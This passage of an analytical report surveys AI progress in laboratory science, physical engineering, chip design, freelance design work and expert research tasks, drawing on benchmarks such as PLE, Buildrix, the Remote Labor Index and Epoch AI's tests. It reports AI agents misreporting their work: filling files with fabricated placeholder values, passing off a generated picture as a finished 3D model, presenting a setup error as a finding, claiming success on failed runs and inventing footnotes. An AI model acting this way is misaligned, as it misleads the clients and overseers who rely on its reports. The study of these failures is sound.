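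OpenAI has also used its models to design new proteins. Its November 2026 paper, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reported laboratory evidence of binding to five different targets. This is a useful first step because many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body. But a molecule that binds to its target can still be ineffective or toxic in a patient.

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, proposes hypotheses. Several agents suggest, criticise and rank ideas, then rework the best. Gary Peltz of Stanford University used it to look for ways to treat liver scarring. The system suggested three types of target, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue, while two drugs that Peltz had picked himself did not. Google's researchers also reported that a drug the system had suggested for leukaemia slowed the growth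 of cancer cells in a dish. In both cases, people chose the disease and did the experiments, and neither result shows that a drug would help a patient.

The co-scientist's most famous success was at Imperial College London, where José Penadés and colleagues had spent years studying pieces of DNA that spread between very different bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that these pieces take tails from various viruses. The co-scientist suggested the same explanation within two days. However, the researchers gave it a well-chosen question and background, and their earlier paper had already shown that the pieces use viral tails. The system connected published facts into a correct hypothesis, which saves time, but the scientists had found the puzzle and done the experiments that confirmed the answer.

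### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, has gone further than any of these results. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico's software searched biological data and identified a protein called TNIK as a target. A second program generated molecules that might block it. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them before the company chose a candidate in early 2021, about 18 months after the project began.

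The rest was conventional drug development, in which people tested the compound in cells, animals and then patients. In a trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 people and the trial mainly tested safety, so the benefit remains uncertain. On 9 September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators normally require before approval. The company says this is the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

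The drug is good evidence that AI can help find both a target and a molecule worth testing. It is weaker evidence about today's agents, because specialised tools from around 2020 found it and experts chose among their suggestions. Many drugs fail in Phase 3.

### Why experiments set the pace

Rentosertib was chosen as a drug candidate more than five years before its first Phase 3 dose. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Faster software could have shortened the first 18 months, but not the time patients' lungs took to change.

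The same limit applies to smaller projects. If a study takes twelve months, and nine of those are spent growing cells, running experiments and waiting for results, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still take nine months. Even the simple mixing experiments in Sydney and Singapore took more than 11 minutes each on average, while a computer needed less than half an hour to check the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

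Laboratories can save time by running many experiments at once, as Ginkgo did with its 36,000 recipes. This works best when each experiment is small and quick. OpenAI notes that making proteins without living cells gives results on the same day, whereas cells have to grow first. Running many experiments at once helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, because then the number of rounds determines how long the project takes.

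AI could speed up laboratory science most by using better judgement to reduce the number of rounds of experiments. A scientist who tests the likeliest cause first may finish in three rounds instead of ten. But the agents in *LabBench* were worst at choosing what to test first, and slow experiments make it harder to train them to improve. A developer can check a million attempted proofs in a few days, but would need years and a great deal of money to learn the outcomes of a million experiments on living cells.

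Social scientists can avoid much of the wait by using existing records, as most of the SnyderBench proposals would. When the records don't contain the right natural experiment, they have to wait for one to happen or run a trial, and a trial of a school programme takes as long as the programme does.

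## Can AI do physical engineering and design?

AI agents can now do much of the calculation and paperwork behind a building, a machine or a chip. On some clearly specified tasks, they score nearly as well as the engineers who did the original work. They are much less reliable at producing a complete design that meets every requirement. In the latest tests, they failed at least five out of six freelance projects, many of which were design work.

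### How physical engineering differs from software

One task in *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), short for Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, is to route cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and fire sprinklers through the ceiling of a hall with 128 equipment cabinets. The engineer gets floor plans, equipment lists, design codes and a 3D model. Nothing can collide, and every row of cabinets must have what it needs. The sprinklers and electrical equipment must have the clearances in the safety codes, and the routes should be short to save money.

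A programmer with a similar puzzle could run the program, see what fails and try again. Engineers can simulate a lot too, but simulations leave things out, and moving a water main after installation is expensive. Manufactured parts also never match the drawing exactly, so the designer has to set tolerances, the amounts a part can deviate and still fit and work.

Safety codes are legally binding, and a licensed professional has to sign off on the design because a mistake can kill people. Clients leave a lot out of their requests, since they expect an engineer to know which code applies and to notice when a drawing is out of date.

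### Physical-Engineering's Last Exam

Han and colleagues at Google built *PLE* with Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests for AI. *PLE* has 85 tasks in four fields. Google is publishing 29 of them with their graders and keeping the rest private for a competition.

The tasks come with an average of 61 files, including superseded drawings and other documents the agent should ignore. In one task, a colleague wants a cost estimate checked against the drainage drawings before it goes to a broker. The agent has to find the errors, correct the subtotal, list each change with the sheet it came from, and write a memo ready for signature.

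Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish, and an AI judge grades these with a rubric. For the other 41, engineers wrote the briefs, AI agents assembled the files and graders, and engineers then checked the result and made many of the tasks harder.

A rubric has a weakness in design work. Two wiring plans can both meet the code even though one costs over 20% more to install, and a list of pass-or-fail criteria gives them the same mark. Most of the 41 tasks therefore use a formula that also rewards a better design:

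score = 0.4 × p + 0.6 × G × Q

Here p is the share of all checks that the design passes. G is 1 if the design meets every safety and feasibility requirement and 0 otherwise. Q is the quality of the design, such as how cheap it is, on a scale from 0 for a basic design that complies with the rules to 1 for the best possible compliant design.

Suppose that no compliant design can cost less than $100,000, a basic one costs $200,000 and the agent's costs $125,000. Dividing the minimum by each design's cost gives 0.5 for the basic design and 0.8 for the agent's. The agent has covered 0.3 of the 0.5 between the basic design and a perfect one, so Q is 0.6. If the agent's design passes all 30 checks, it scores 0.76. If it fails one safety check, G becomes 0 and the score falls to 0.39. The drop is steep but reasonable, because nobody should build the design until someone has fixed the fault.

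The best system, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, averaged 50.6%. Its results varied by field:

| Field | Tasks | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 18 | Lay out a campus and its roads around protected wetlands | 69.9% |
| Electrical | 27 | Size switchboards, cable trays and 32 circuits | 50.7% |
| Structural | 10 | Size a steel roof to carry drifting snow | 46.6% |
| Mechanical | 30 | Choose cooling equipment with the lowest cost over 25 years | 40.5% |

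GPT-6 Astra came second with 48.3%, at about half the cost per task ($9.15 compared with $17.18). The difference in score is too small to tell which model is better at engineering, particularly as Opus 5.5 also judged the rubrics and the researchers found signs that models slightly favour their own work.

Opus 5.5 rarely failed completely. On the 41 co-authored tasks, the items it delivered passed 91% of their checks on average, but only 41.3% of the items met every safety and feasibility requirement. Small error rates add up when a design must meet every requirement. A designer who meets each of 20 independent requirements 95% of the time will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. The results were also inconsistent. When the same system repeated a task three times, its best and worst scores differed by 15 points on average.

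Han and colleagues compare models only with one another, so the scores don't show how far the models are from a competent engineer. An engineer working without a reviewer would make mistakes too. The co-authored tasks are also harder than a random sample of engineering work, because the agents that built them kept redesigning each task until Claude Opus 5 could no longer do well on it.

### Buildrix: agents against the engineers who did the work

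*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller benchmark that does have an expert baseline. It contains eight tasks that people had already completed in real building-engineering projects. Five are about running buildings, such as fitting a simplified model of how a building heats and cools, or shifting its energy use to different hours. The other three are modeling a heat pump, predicting how many people will be in a building the next day, and collecting weather data.

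The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI at three levels of reasoning effort, on up to three versions of each task (described below). The 414 runs cost about $253 in total. When requests were clearly specified, the agents scored 78 out of 100 on average and the engineers scored 84. An agent took 9 minutes and cost $0.58 per run, while the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours per task.

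The six-point gap understates how far the agents trailed the engineers on most tasks. On two of the eight tasks, the engineers scored only 27 and 56 because the scoring set the pass mark close to their own results. They must have averaged about 98 on the other six. Agents matched or beat the engineer on three tasks, including the two where the engineers scored low.

The engineers, however, succeeded on every task, while the agents succeeded in 79% of runs. But the researchers only accepted tasks on which the engineer's own work passed. Some agents also had a faulty setup. For example, OpenAI's models had no internet access, so they couldn't download the weather data.

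Most of these tasks consist of modelling and data analysis, which an agent can do by writing code. None requires a full set of building drawings. This is probably part of why agents did better here than on *PLE*, where they have to reconcile dozens of documents and often produce drawings or 3D models.

### Why clearer requests raised the score from 27 to 75

Jiang and colleagues asked each engineer to describe the task as if assigning it to a colleague. An AI reviewer then asked about anything unclear, such as the data to use, the files to deliver and how to score them, and wrote a structured request from the answers. On the seven tasks that had both versions, the agents' average score rose from 27 with the original request to 75 with the structured one, and their success rate rose from 5% to 76%.

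Much of this improvement came from learning what the grader required. Of 120 failed runs on the original requests, the researchers' AI grader attributed 101 to unclear requirements, and in most of those the agent had done reasonable engineering. Some runs delivered one combined file instead of seven daily ones. All nine Claude runs on the weather task retrieved the correct data but failed for leaving out coordinate columns that nobody had asked for. A manager who got that file from a junior engineer would probably ask for the missing columns, so a score near zero understates how useful the work was.

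Still, the agents could not ask for missing information, and an employer who delegates work to them has to provide it somehow. The structured requests took a median of 65 minutes of the engineer's time and 16 rounds of questions. That is less than the 8 to 160 hours the original work took, but much more than the agent's 9 minutes. Most of these engineers had built agents before, so others might need longer.

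When the engineers gave the agents tips, procedures and sample code, the average score fell from 77 to 74 and the success rate from 79% to 68%. On the heat-pump task, 15 of the 18 runs with this advice followed the engineer's method and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. Eleven runs that examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature found that the pump behaves differently in cold weather, which the engineer's method had missed. They scored between 99.5 and 100. Eight tasks are too few to conclude that expert advice is generally harmful, but here it sometimes kept agents from outscoring the engineer.

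An engineer who glanced at the files could easily have mistaken some failures for finished work. When agents couldn't reach the weather service or run the required simulator, several filled the files with made-up placeholder values in the correct format. Nine such runs on the weather task scored 50 out of 100.

### Designing chips

Chip design is closer to software than most physical engineering is, because engineers describe and simulate nearly everything on a computer before a factory makes it. They judge a design by how much electricity it uses, how fast it runs and how much silicon it takes up (power, performance and area). Smaller chips are cheaper because more fit on each wafer. The three goals conflict, because running a circuit faster usually takes more power and packing parts closely can make them overheat.

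OpenAI has used its AI to improve the design of a graphics processor from the chipmaker AMD, with gains of up to 14%. Some of the improvements are in a design that has gone to manufacturing. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because fixing a mistake after that point can take months and cost millions of dollars. But 14% is the best result, so the chip as a whole may have improved much less.

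AI also works on chips that guide light. In *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), agents use engineering software to design optical components and circuits. One task is to design a device that separates light into four channels by wavelength, using tiny rings tuned by heaters. Better separation may need more power, and heat from one ring can disturb the next.

GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design on all 16 open-ended tasks, meaning that each design passed checks for things like geometry, wiring and manufacturability. Only two of the 16 designs came within 5% of all their performance targets. On ten other tasks, agents had to recreate a device from a published paper. Every final design was valid, but no system met the targets on more than three of these tasks. Three models tied for the best overall pass rate, at 5 of 26 tasks (19.2%).

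The agents had limited time and a limited number of tests for each design. Giving a weaker model four hours instead of two and 60 tests instead of 40 raised its valid designs from three to six out of 16. Human specialists had shown that each open-ended task had a valid design, but not necessarily one that could reach the targets. The low pass rate is therefore better evidence that agents struggle with conflicting goals than that a human would beat them in the same two hours.

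### The dispute over AlphaChip

Claims that AI designs chips better than people are older than today's agents, and the best-known one is still disputed. In 2021, Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described in *Nature* a reinforcement learning system, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memory. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than human engineers' in power, performance and area. Google has used it in several generations of its own AI chips.

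Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that older techniques and commercial software often matched or outperformed it. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who works for a company that sells such software, argued that the *Nature* paper left out data and details that others needed to check it.

Google's researchers replied that Kahng's team had not trained the system on earlier chips first, had used far less computing power and had stopped the training too soon. The missing training on earlier chips matters most, because it was central to the method. But the critics also had good reason to be dissatisfied, since outsiders could not repeat the experiment on Google's private designs. *Nature* investigated and in 2024 added information to the paper without retracting it.

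Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are fit for production. It doesn't show whether they are better than the layouts the best engineers could produce with the best commercial software. Determining that would require a comparison on the same chips that both sides accept.

### A jet engine in four weeks

MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes a spring 2026 contest in which 31 MIT undergraduates in seven teams had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine, with AI as their main source of engineering help. The target was 50 to 100 pounds of thrust in five one-minute runs. The students had almost unlimited use of leading language models, as well as machine shops and professional design software. Staff were there mainly to keep them safe.

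AI helped most at the start. Teams used it to summarise textbooks, learn software, find suppliers and compare designs, and most had an initial design within a week. In the second week, as they began detailed drawings and ordered parts, they ran into problems with the AI's invented facts, flattery and poor understanding of physical objects. Suppliers then caused delays. Those found by AI were not interested in working to the tight schedule, and those that delivered usually knew someone on the team.

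Two teams completed full engine tests by the end of May. One, Fast and Fractured, had relied heavily on AI to choose its design, and nobody on the team had worked on gas turbines before. It was the only finalist whose small test combustor, the part where the fuel burns, lit on the first attempt. But when the team fired the complete engine, the spinning rotor rubbed against its housing and seized.

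The winners, 811 Crew, had mostly resisted using AI. Some had taken classes on gas turbines, and others had experience building things. Their engine started, switched to jet fuel and produced thrust, though MIT's account doesn't include a thrust figure.

Two teams are too few to show that AI led to the worse engine. The winners also knew more about turbines, and across the contest, students in later years did better. A rotor can rub because of a design error, an inaccurate part or poor assembly, and MIT AeroAstro doesn't say which caused the rubbing here. Andreea Bobu, one of the professors, thought the winners' scepticism about AI had made them slower.

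The contest is better evidence about what limits the speed of engineering. Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, said that manufacturing, rather than design or analysis, determined how fast the work went. As in laboratory science, faster thinking does little to shorten the physical work.

### Freelance projects and paying clients

Many designers deliver files instead of objects, so their work doesn't have to wait for manufacturing. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 freelance projects of this kind, including 3D models, architecture, graphic design and animation, and some audio, data analysis and web development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The median project took a person 11.5 hours.

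Each project has a client's brief and files, and the work a paid professional delivered. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched the index in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

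Some reports, including Import AI (2026), give 16.1% for Fable 5 instead of 15.8%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% to 38 out of 240, so the lower figure appears to come from the completed test and is the better one to use. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out after July and would probably score higher.

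Better models explain only part of the rise. The July tests also used stronger scaffolds, in which a second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. These changes are a fair way to find out what AI can do, and $150 is still well below the average project price of about $600, but they make the comparison with 2025 less direct.

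### What clients would reject

In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone, delivered as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' rings, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and a client would not have accepted the ring. Fable 5's animated advertisement for a tree-care company and its floor plan for a bathroom renovation also fell short, although both were better than older models' work.

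Worse, in the bathroom project GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room that it had made with an image generator. The actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work and not discovered the problem until a builder needed the model.

AI judges tend to miss such faults. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its average matched human judgements of earlier models. The judge mostly ranked the models in the right order, but it then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the figure from human judges. To judge the work properly, an agent has to open each file in the right program and inspect it as a client would. Agents that struggle to make the files also find this difficult. Without reliable AI judges, design is also harder to improve through training than mathematics,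 which has proof checkers.

Projects that take people longer were not harder for the models. They failed at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music from a recording, but took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. The tests by Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI also included graphic design, and all the models' work in those tests needed revision.

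### Why BenchCAD scores are so much higher

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design (CAD), which means building precise models of objects on a computer. The 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index came from an older model, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Fable 5 was tested on both, and its BenchCAD score of 67.5% was more than four times its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI notes that the Claude scores come from a modified version of BenchCAD, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

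A CAD benchmark can consist of many separate problems with known answers, so an AI that solves most of them gets most of the marks. A freelance project combines many such steps, and some have no single right answer. The ring needs an accurate CAD model, prongs that look like a jeweller's work, and pictures that match the model. One visible fault can make the whole project fail, just as failing one safety requirement loses most of the marks on a *PLE* design.

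Progress on BenchCAD also didn't carry over fully to OpenAI's internal design tasks. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the BenchCAD score rose 12.6 points, from 83.3% to 95.9%, but the score on the internal tasks rose only 2.6 points, from 47.4% to 50.0%.

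## What do experts still do better, and why?

Experts are still better at judging whether their own work is good enough. They notice when a result looks wrong, and they know what a colleague or client would send back. The most direct evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tested whether AI models could do its employees' work. In the latest round, in November 2026, the best model averaged 82%, but no model met Epoch's standard on any task.

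### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch publishes reports, data and charts about AI. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list 11 tasks in *The Epoch Brief*, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

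The rubric listed what Epoch would expect of an employee, so a score of 100% would mean a model could take over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%. The models did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that needed broader judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined work.

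*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round on 17 November, in which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, but not of an employee. So models may be able to do some of an organisation's contract work before they can replace any of its employees.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. But their scores on Epoch's own work differ by 17 points, which suggests that the benchmarks don't measure something that matters in a job. Chance could explain part of the gap, because the tests contain few tasks. If the two rounds were equally hard, Fable also gained 17 points from one version to the next, while Astra gained nothing.

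Epoch's test is stricter than a normal first month at work. A new employee usually gets comments on a draft and has time to learn what colleagues want, whereas the models had to get everything right on the first try. A capable new hire might also score below 100% under those conditions.

### Why 65% is still a failed task

A model that meets 65% of the criteria may have done less than 65% of the work. If a rubric has 20 criteria and the model meets 13, the person who receives the result doesn't know which seven it missed and has to check all 20. Those seven may also take the longest to fix. A single miss can make the rest of the work useless, as when a chart is well drawn but shows the wrong data.

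Fixing an AI's work can take longer than starting again. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to automate three of his tasks in February. For one task, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the results of a survey, and it wrote an article about them. Ho sent about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude added the missing graphs and links but made new mistakes, and the final version had so many small errors that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

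Hong and colleagues suggest that this threshold helps explain why AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores, since the biggest savings come only when people can stop checking the AI's work, as with GDPval. That is plausible, but companies also have other reasons to adopt AI slowly, such as cost and legal risk.

Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing tasks that AI can do lowers the average score, so the average understates how much of Epoch's work AI can handle.

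Automating one task may move a person's effort to another task. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, whose hosts write questions in advance. Even if Claude wrote better questions, the hosts would still have to understand the answers and think of good follow-ups during the conversation.

### A flawed experiment and a cluttered chart

In one of the research tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce (the token budget), so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

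The low limit was an ordinary mistake of the kind a pilot is meant to catch before the main experiment. An experienced researcher who saw more than a fifth of the runs come back empty would suspect the setup first, then raise the limit and rerun them. Astra had the same evidence but misread it.

In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and had to produce a new one in the same style. It included so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer who did the same task made a clean, simple chart. Since Fable 5.1 can usually draw a basic chart, the hard part was probably deciding what to leave out.

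Both cases suggest that the models are poor judges of when their work is good enough. So does Hong's finding that models in the November round struggled to pick out the key results of their research. Agents also tend to report success when they have failed. In *FrontierChallenge*, they did so in most of the failed runs that used Claude Code. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval, and Epoch AI subtitled its summary "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

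This weakness has shrunk, but more slowly than the weaknesses in carrying out the work. Another of Ho's tasks in February was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the original's, and it had no feature for comparing scenarios. Anyone comparing the site with the original could have seen both faults. The faults in Astra's pilot were harder to spot because a reader had to know why the runs were empty.

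### First attempts and a preference for their own work

In Epoch's November research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. An inability to keep going can't fully explain this, because Fable 5 kept improving a training recipe for nearly nine days in Prime Intellect's speedrun. The speedrun gave it a score after every experiment, and it could see that a better result was possible. Epoch's tasks gave the models no feedback to show that a first draft was poor.

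Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* gives a small example of what happens when somebody does ask for more. A reporter at the technology newsletter set up an agent based on Fable 5 to imitate the editor, Casey Newton. The agent's first column, about layoffs at Microsoft, was mediocre. The reporter had it compare the column with Newton's real ones, and it worked out that his columns focus on who made a decision and who bears the consequences. It rewrote its guidelines, and its later arguments were more concrete.

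So a model's first attempt can be much worse than what it can produce. The newer model also seems to have used criticism better than Opus 4.5 did with Ho's comments, but this is weak evidence of progress because it rests on one reporter's impression of a different task. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, stronger models were clearly better at retrying ideas that had failed once. Models therefore rely less on first attempts than they used to when their work is scored, but Hong still found this reliance in the newest models when there was no score.

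Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with this preference has little reason to revise. It may also rank the work of other agents badly, or reject a colleague's improvement.

Other tests also suggest that AI judges favor AI work. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge rated GPT-5.5's freelance work far too highly, and the AI judges in Havranek and Irsova's study rated journals' own reports much lower than the economists did. These judges may favor a style that AI models share, rather than their own work in particular. A preference for AI work is not always a mistake, since former journal editors also preferred Claude's reports to those of human experts. But there is no good evidence that the bias has shrunk, and models from late 2026 still had it.

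### Context that employees absorb on the job

Employees know many things that nobody puts in a request, such as which mistakes annoy the editor and which figures the director distrusts. Ho thought Claude's article was weaker partly because Claude had too little information about his preferences. Agents' scores on building-engineering tasks nearly tripled when the request spelled out what the engineer wanted.

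The Platformer experiment tested how far documents can fill this gap. The reporter gave Fable 5 nearly six years of the newsletter's posts, every edit Newton had made to the reporter's articles, and nearly a year of the team's private chats. Claude turned the archive into a style guide detailed enough to cover how Newton refers to colleagues.

The agent had some success as a columnist. Newton accepted its first pitch, and although the agent broke down partway through the writing, it produced a good column with some help. About half its columns contained a factual error, a rate the reporter considered not much worse than a human writer's.

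The agent was much less useful as an editor. The reporter found about 70% of its comments off the mark, compared with about 5% of Newton's. For example, it objected to the word "dunk" for an angry social media post, a term Platformer's readers would have understood. The agent was still worth consulting for the other 30%, because it answered so quickly.

These percentages are one person's rough estimates, and imitating a particular editor is a harsh test. Still, the agent had far more background than most new employees read, so a lack of documents can't explain most of the bad comments. Some of what Newton knows may never have been written down. The agent may also have had what it needed in the archive without recognizing which parts applied.

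Models have become better at using context. Six months earlier, too much instruction confused the reporter's agents, and their columns were more formulaic. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model is better than earlier models at filling in gaps from context and asking focused questions. Asking questions would matter a lot at work, because an employee who doesn't know what the boss wants can usually ask and find out in a minute.

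### Learning from experience

People usually get better at a job by doing it. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can improve on the job only by using notes or records of its earlier attempts. Epoch tests this kind of improvement with EBR-bench, by having a model play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly.

Epoch AI's *The future of AI* reports that in July 2026 the leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert humans. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three later models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, were the first to improve substantially, and they did so in only 10 playthroughs.

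The weakness in learning from practice has shrunk more clearly from one generation of AI to the next than any other. The result is about one game, however, and a model can gain as much from practice as people do and still play worse than they do. A game's rules also stay the same, and its result comes soon after the decisions that caused it. A researcher may wait months to learn that a project was a bad idea, and the next project will be different.

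Changes in the workplace can also make an agent worse at tasks it could already do. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds new tools, skills and specialist helper agents to an agent's scaffold in stages, then measures whether the agent can still do its earlier tasks. Leading agents sometimes failed tasks they had solved before, even though their weights had not changed. In the worst case, performance on the earlier tasks fell by 34.7%. When agents tried to learn from their own experience as the scaffold grew, the results were inconsistent. New tools may confuse a human employee too, but would rarely make them forget how to do last week's work.

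### How errors accumulate

Long projects are hard partly because there are so many chances to go wrong. Suppose that a project has 100 steps, that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and that a mistake in one step has no effect on the others. The chance that every step succeeds is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each step is independent and a single error ruins the project, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would fail at nearly two-thirds of 100-step projects. It would have an even chance of finishing a project of about 69 steps. If it got 99.9% of steps right, that length would rise tenfold, to about 693 steps.

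The calculation assumes that every mistake is permanent, but people make mistakes all the time and fix most of them. If an agent finds and repairs a share c of its mistakes before they do any harm, the chance of finishing n steps with no lasting mistake is

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − c))ⁿ

| Share of mistakes repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
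| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. Agents could translate half a million lines of Bun because the compiler, the reviewers and a million checks caught nearly all of their many mistakes. But no test suite could detect that the token budget in Astra's pilot experiment was too low, so Astra had to notice the problem itself.

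Agents also have to repair their mistakes in time. Ho's third task in February was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. The job takes a person about two hours of dull work. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but left out some footnotes and invented the rest. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers. An agent can delete a bad footnote from a draft, but not from an email it has already sent.

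Real mistakes are not independent, either. A wrong setting at the start can spoil every later step, and a model that checks its own work may miss a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake. Both problems make a project more likely to fail than you would expect from the share of steps an agent gets right. But mistakes may also cluster in a few difficult projects, in which case more of the others will succeed.

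OpenAI's figures for its own research agents suggest that success falls more slowly with task length than it would if mistakes came at a constant rate and were never repaired. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Under those assumptions, they should have completed about 21% of tasks twice as long (0.46 × 0.46), but they completed 35% of tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Self-correction may be part of the reason, but so may the researchers' choice of which long tasks to delegate. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that take people longer were no harder for the models.

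Agents have become better at long tasks. OpenAI's success rates have risen since March, and Mantell and Stewart describe rapid progress on SpireClimb, a test based on the strategy game *Slay the Spire*. In this test, a model has to make a long series of decisions and click the right things on the screen without help. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%.

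At the hardest difficulty, where a player can make fewer mistakes and still win, Astra won 17% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The original game is nearly ten years old, so the models may have known it from their training. On the hardest setting of its 2026 sequel, which is easier, Astra won 35% of runs and top players win about 95%. The models can now play for long stretches, but top players still make far fewer serious mistakes.

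### Which weakness matters most?

AI agents' poor judgement of their own work probably explains more of their gap with experts than any other weakness, because several of the others depend on it. An agent that could recognise a poor first draft would have a reason to write a second. It would also choose a person's work over its own when the person's was better, and fix more of its mistakes before they accumulated. Judgement is also harder to train than coding, because there is often no automatic check to learn from.

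Missing context and a lack of practice are easier to remedy. An employer can supply documents and let an agent repeat a task, and the newest models make better use of both. Yet Fable 5.2, which learned from practice almost as well as people on EBR-bench, did not meet the employee standard on any of Epoch's tasks. But Epoch's October test allowed only one attempt per task, so the model had no chance to practice. It might do considerably better after a few months of feedback from the same colleagues.

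Better judgement might not be enough, however. In the shadow evaluations of AI research, an AI reviewer pointed out many of the real faults, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of running better experiments. Ho told Claude what was wrong with its article and still got an unusable one. Those agents ran on Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, so the newest models may respond better to criticism.

An experiment could test whether a model lacks skill or only the judgement to use it. An Epoch employee could tell the model that its work was not good enough, without saying why, and let it try again. If the next version passed, the model would already have had the skill and lacked only the judgement. If it failed even after the employee explained every fault, it would lack some of the skill.

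## How much faster do experts work with AI?

AI made many software developers and AI researchers more productive in 2026, but estimates of the gain range from almost nothing to fourfold or more. They vary so much partly because people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them, and partly because finishing tasks faster is different from getting more done.

How much AI speeds up experts, or its uplift, is a separate question from whether AI can match them. AI can still provide a large uplift if it has weaknesses that keep it from replacing an expert. For example, a program that picks the ten most relevant papers out of a thousand can save a chemist days, even if it can't plan an experiment. Superhuman skill at one part of a job also doesn't guarantee a large uplift. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician, but it has hardly sped up mathematics, because arithmetic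 takes up little of a mathematician's time.

### The developers who thought they were faster

To know how much time AI saved on a task, a person has to know how long the task would have taken without AI. People normally do a task only once, so they have to guess.

METR measured how AI affected developers' speed in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task, so the two sets of tasks should have been about equally hard on average.

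The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. After the trial, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

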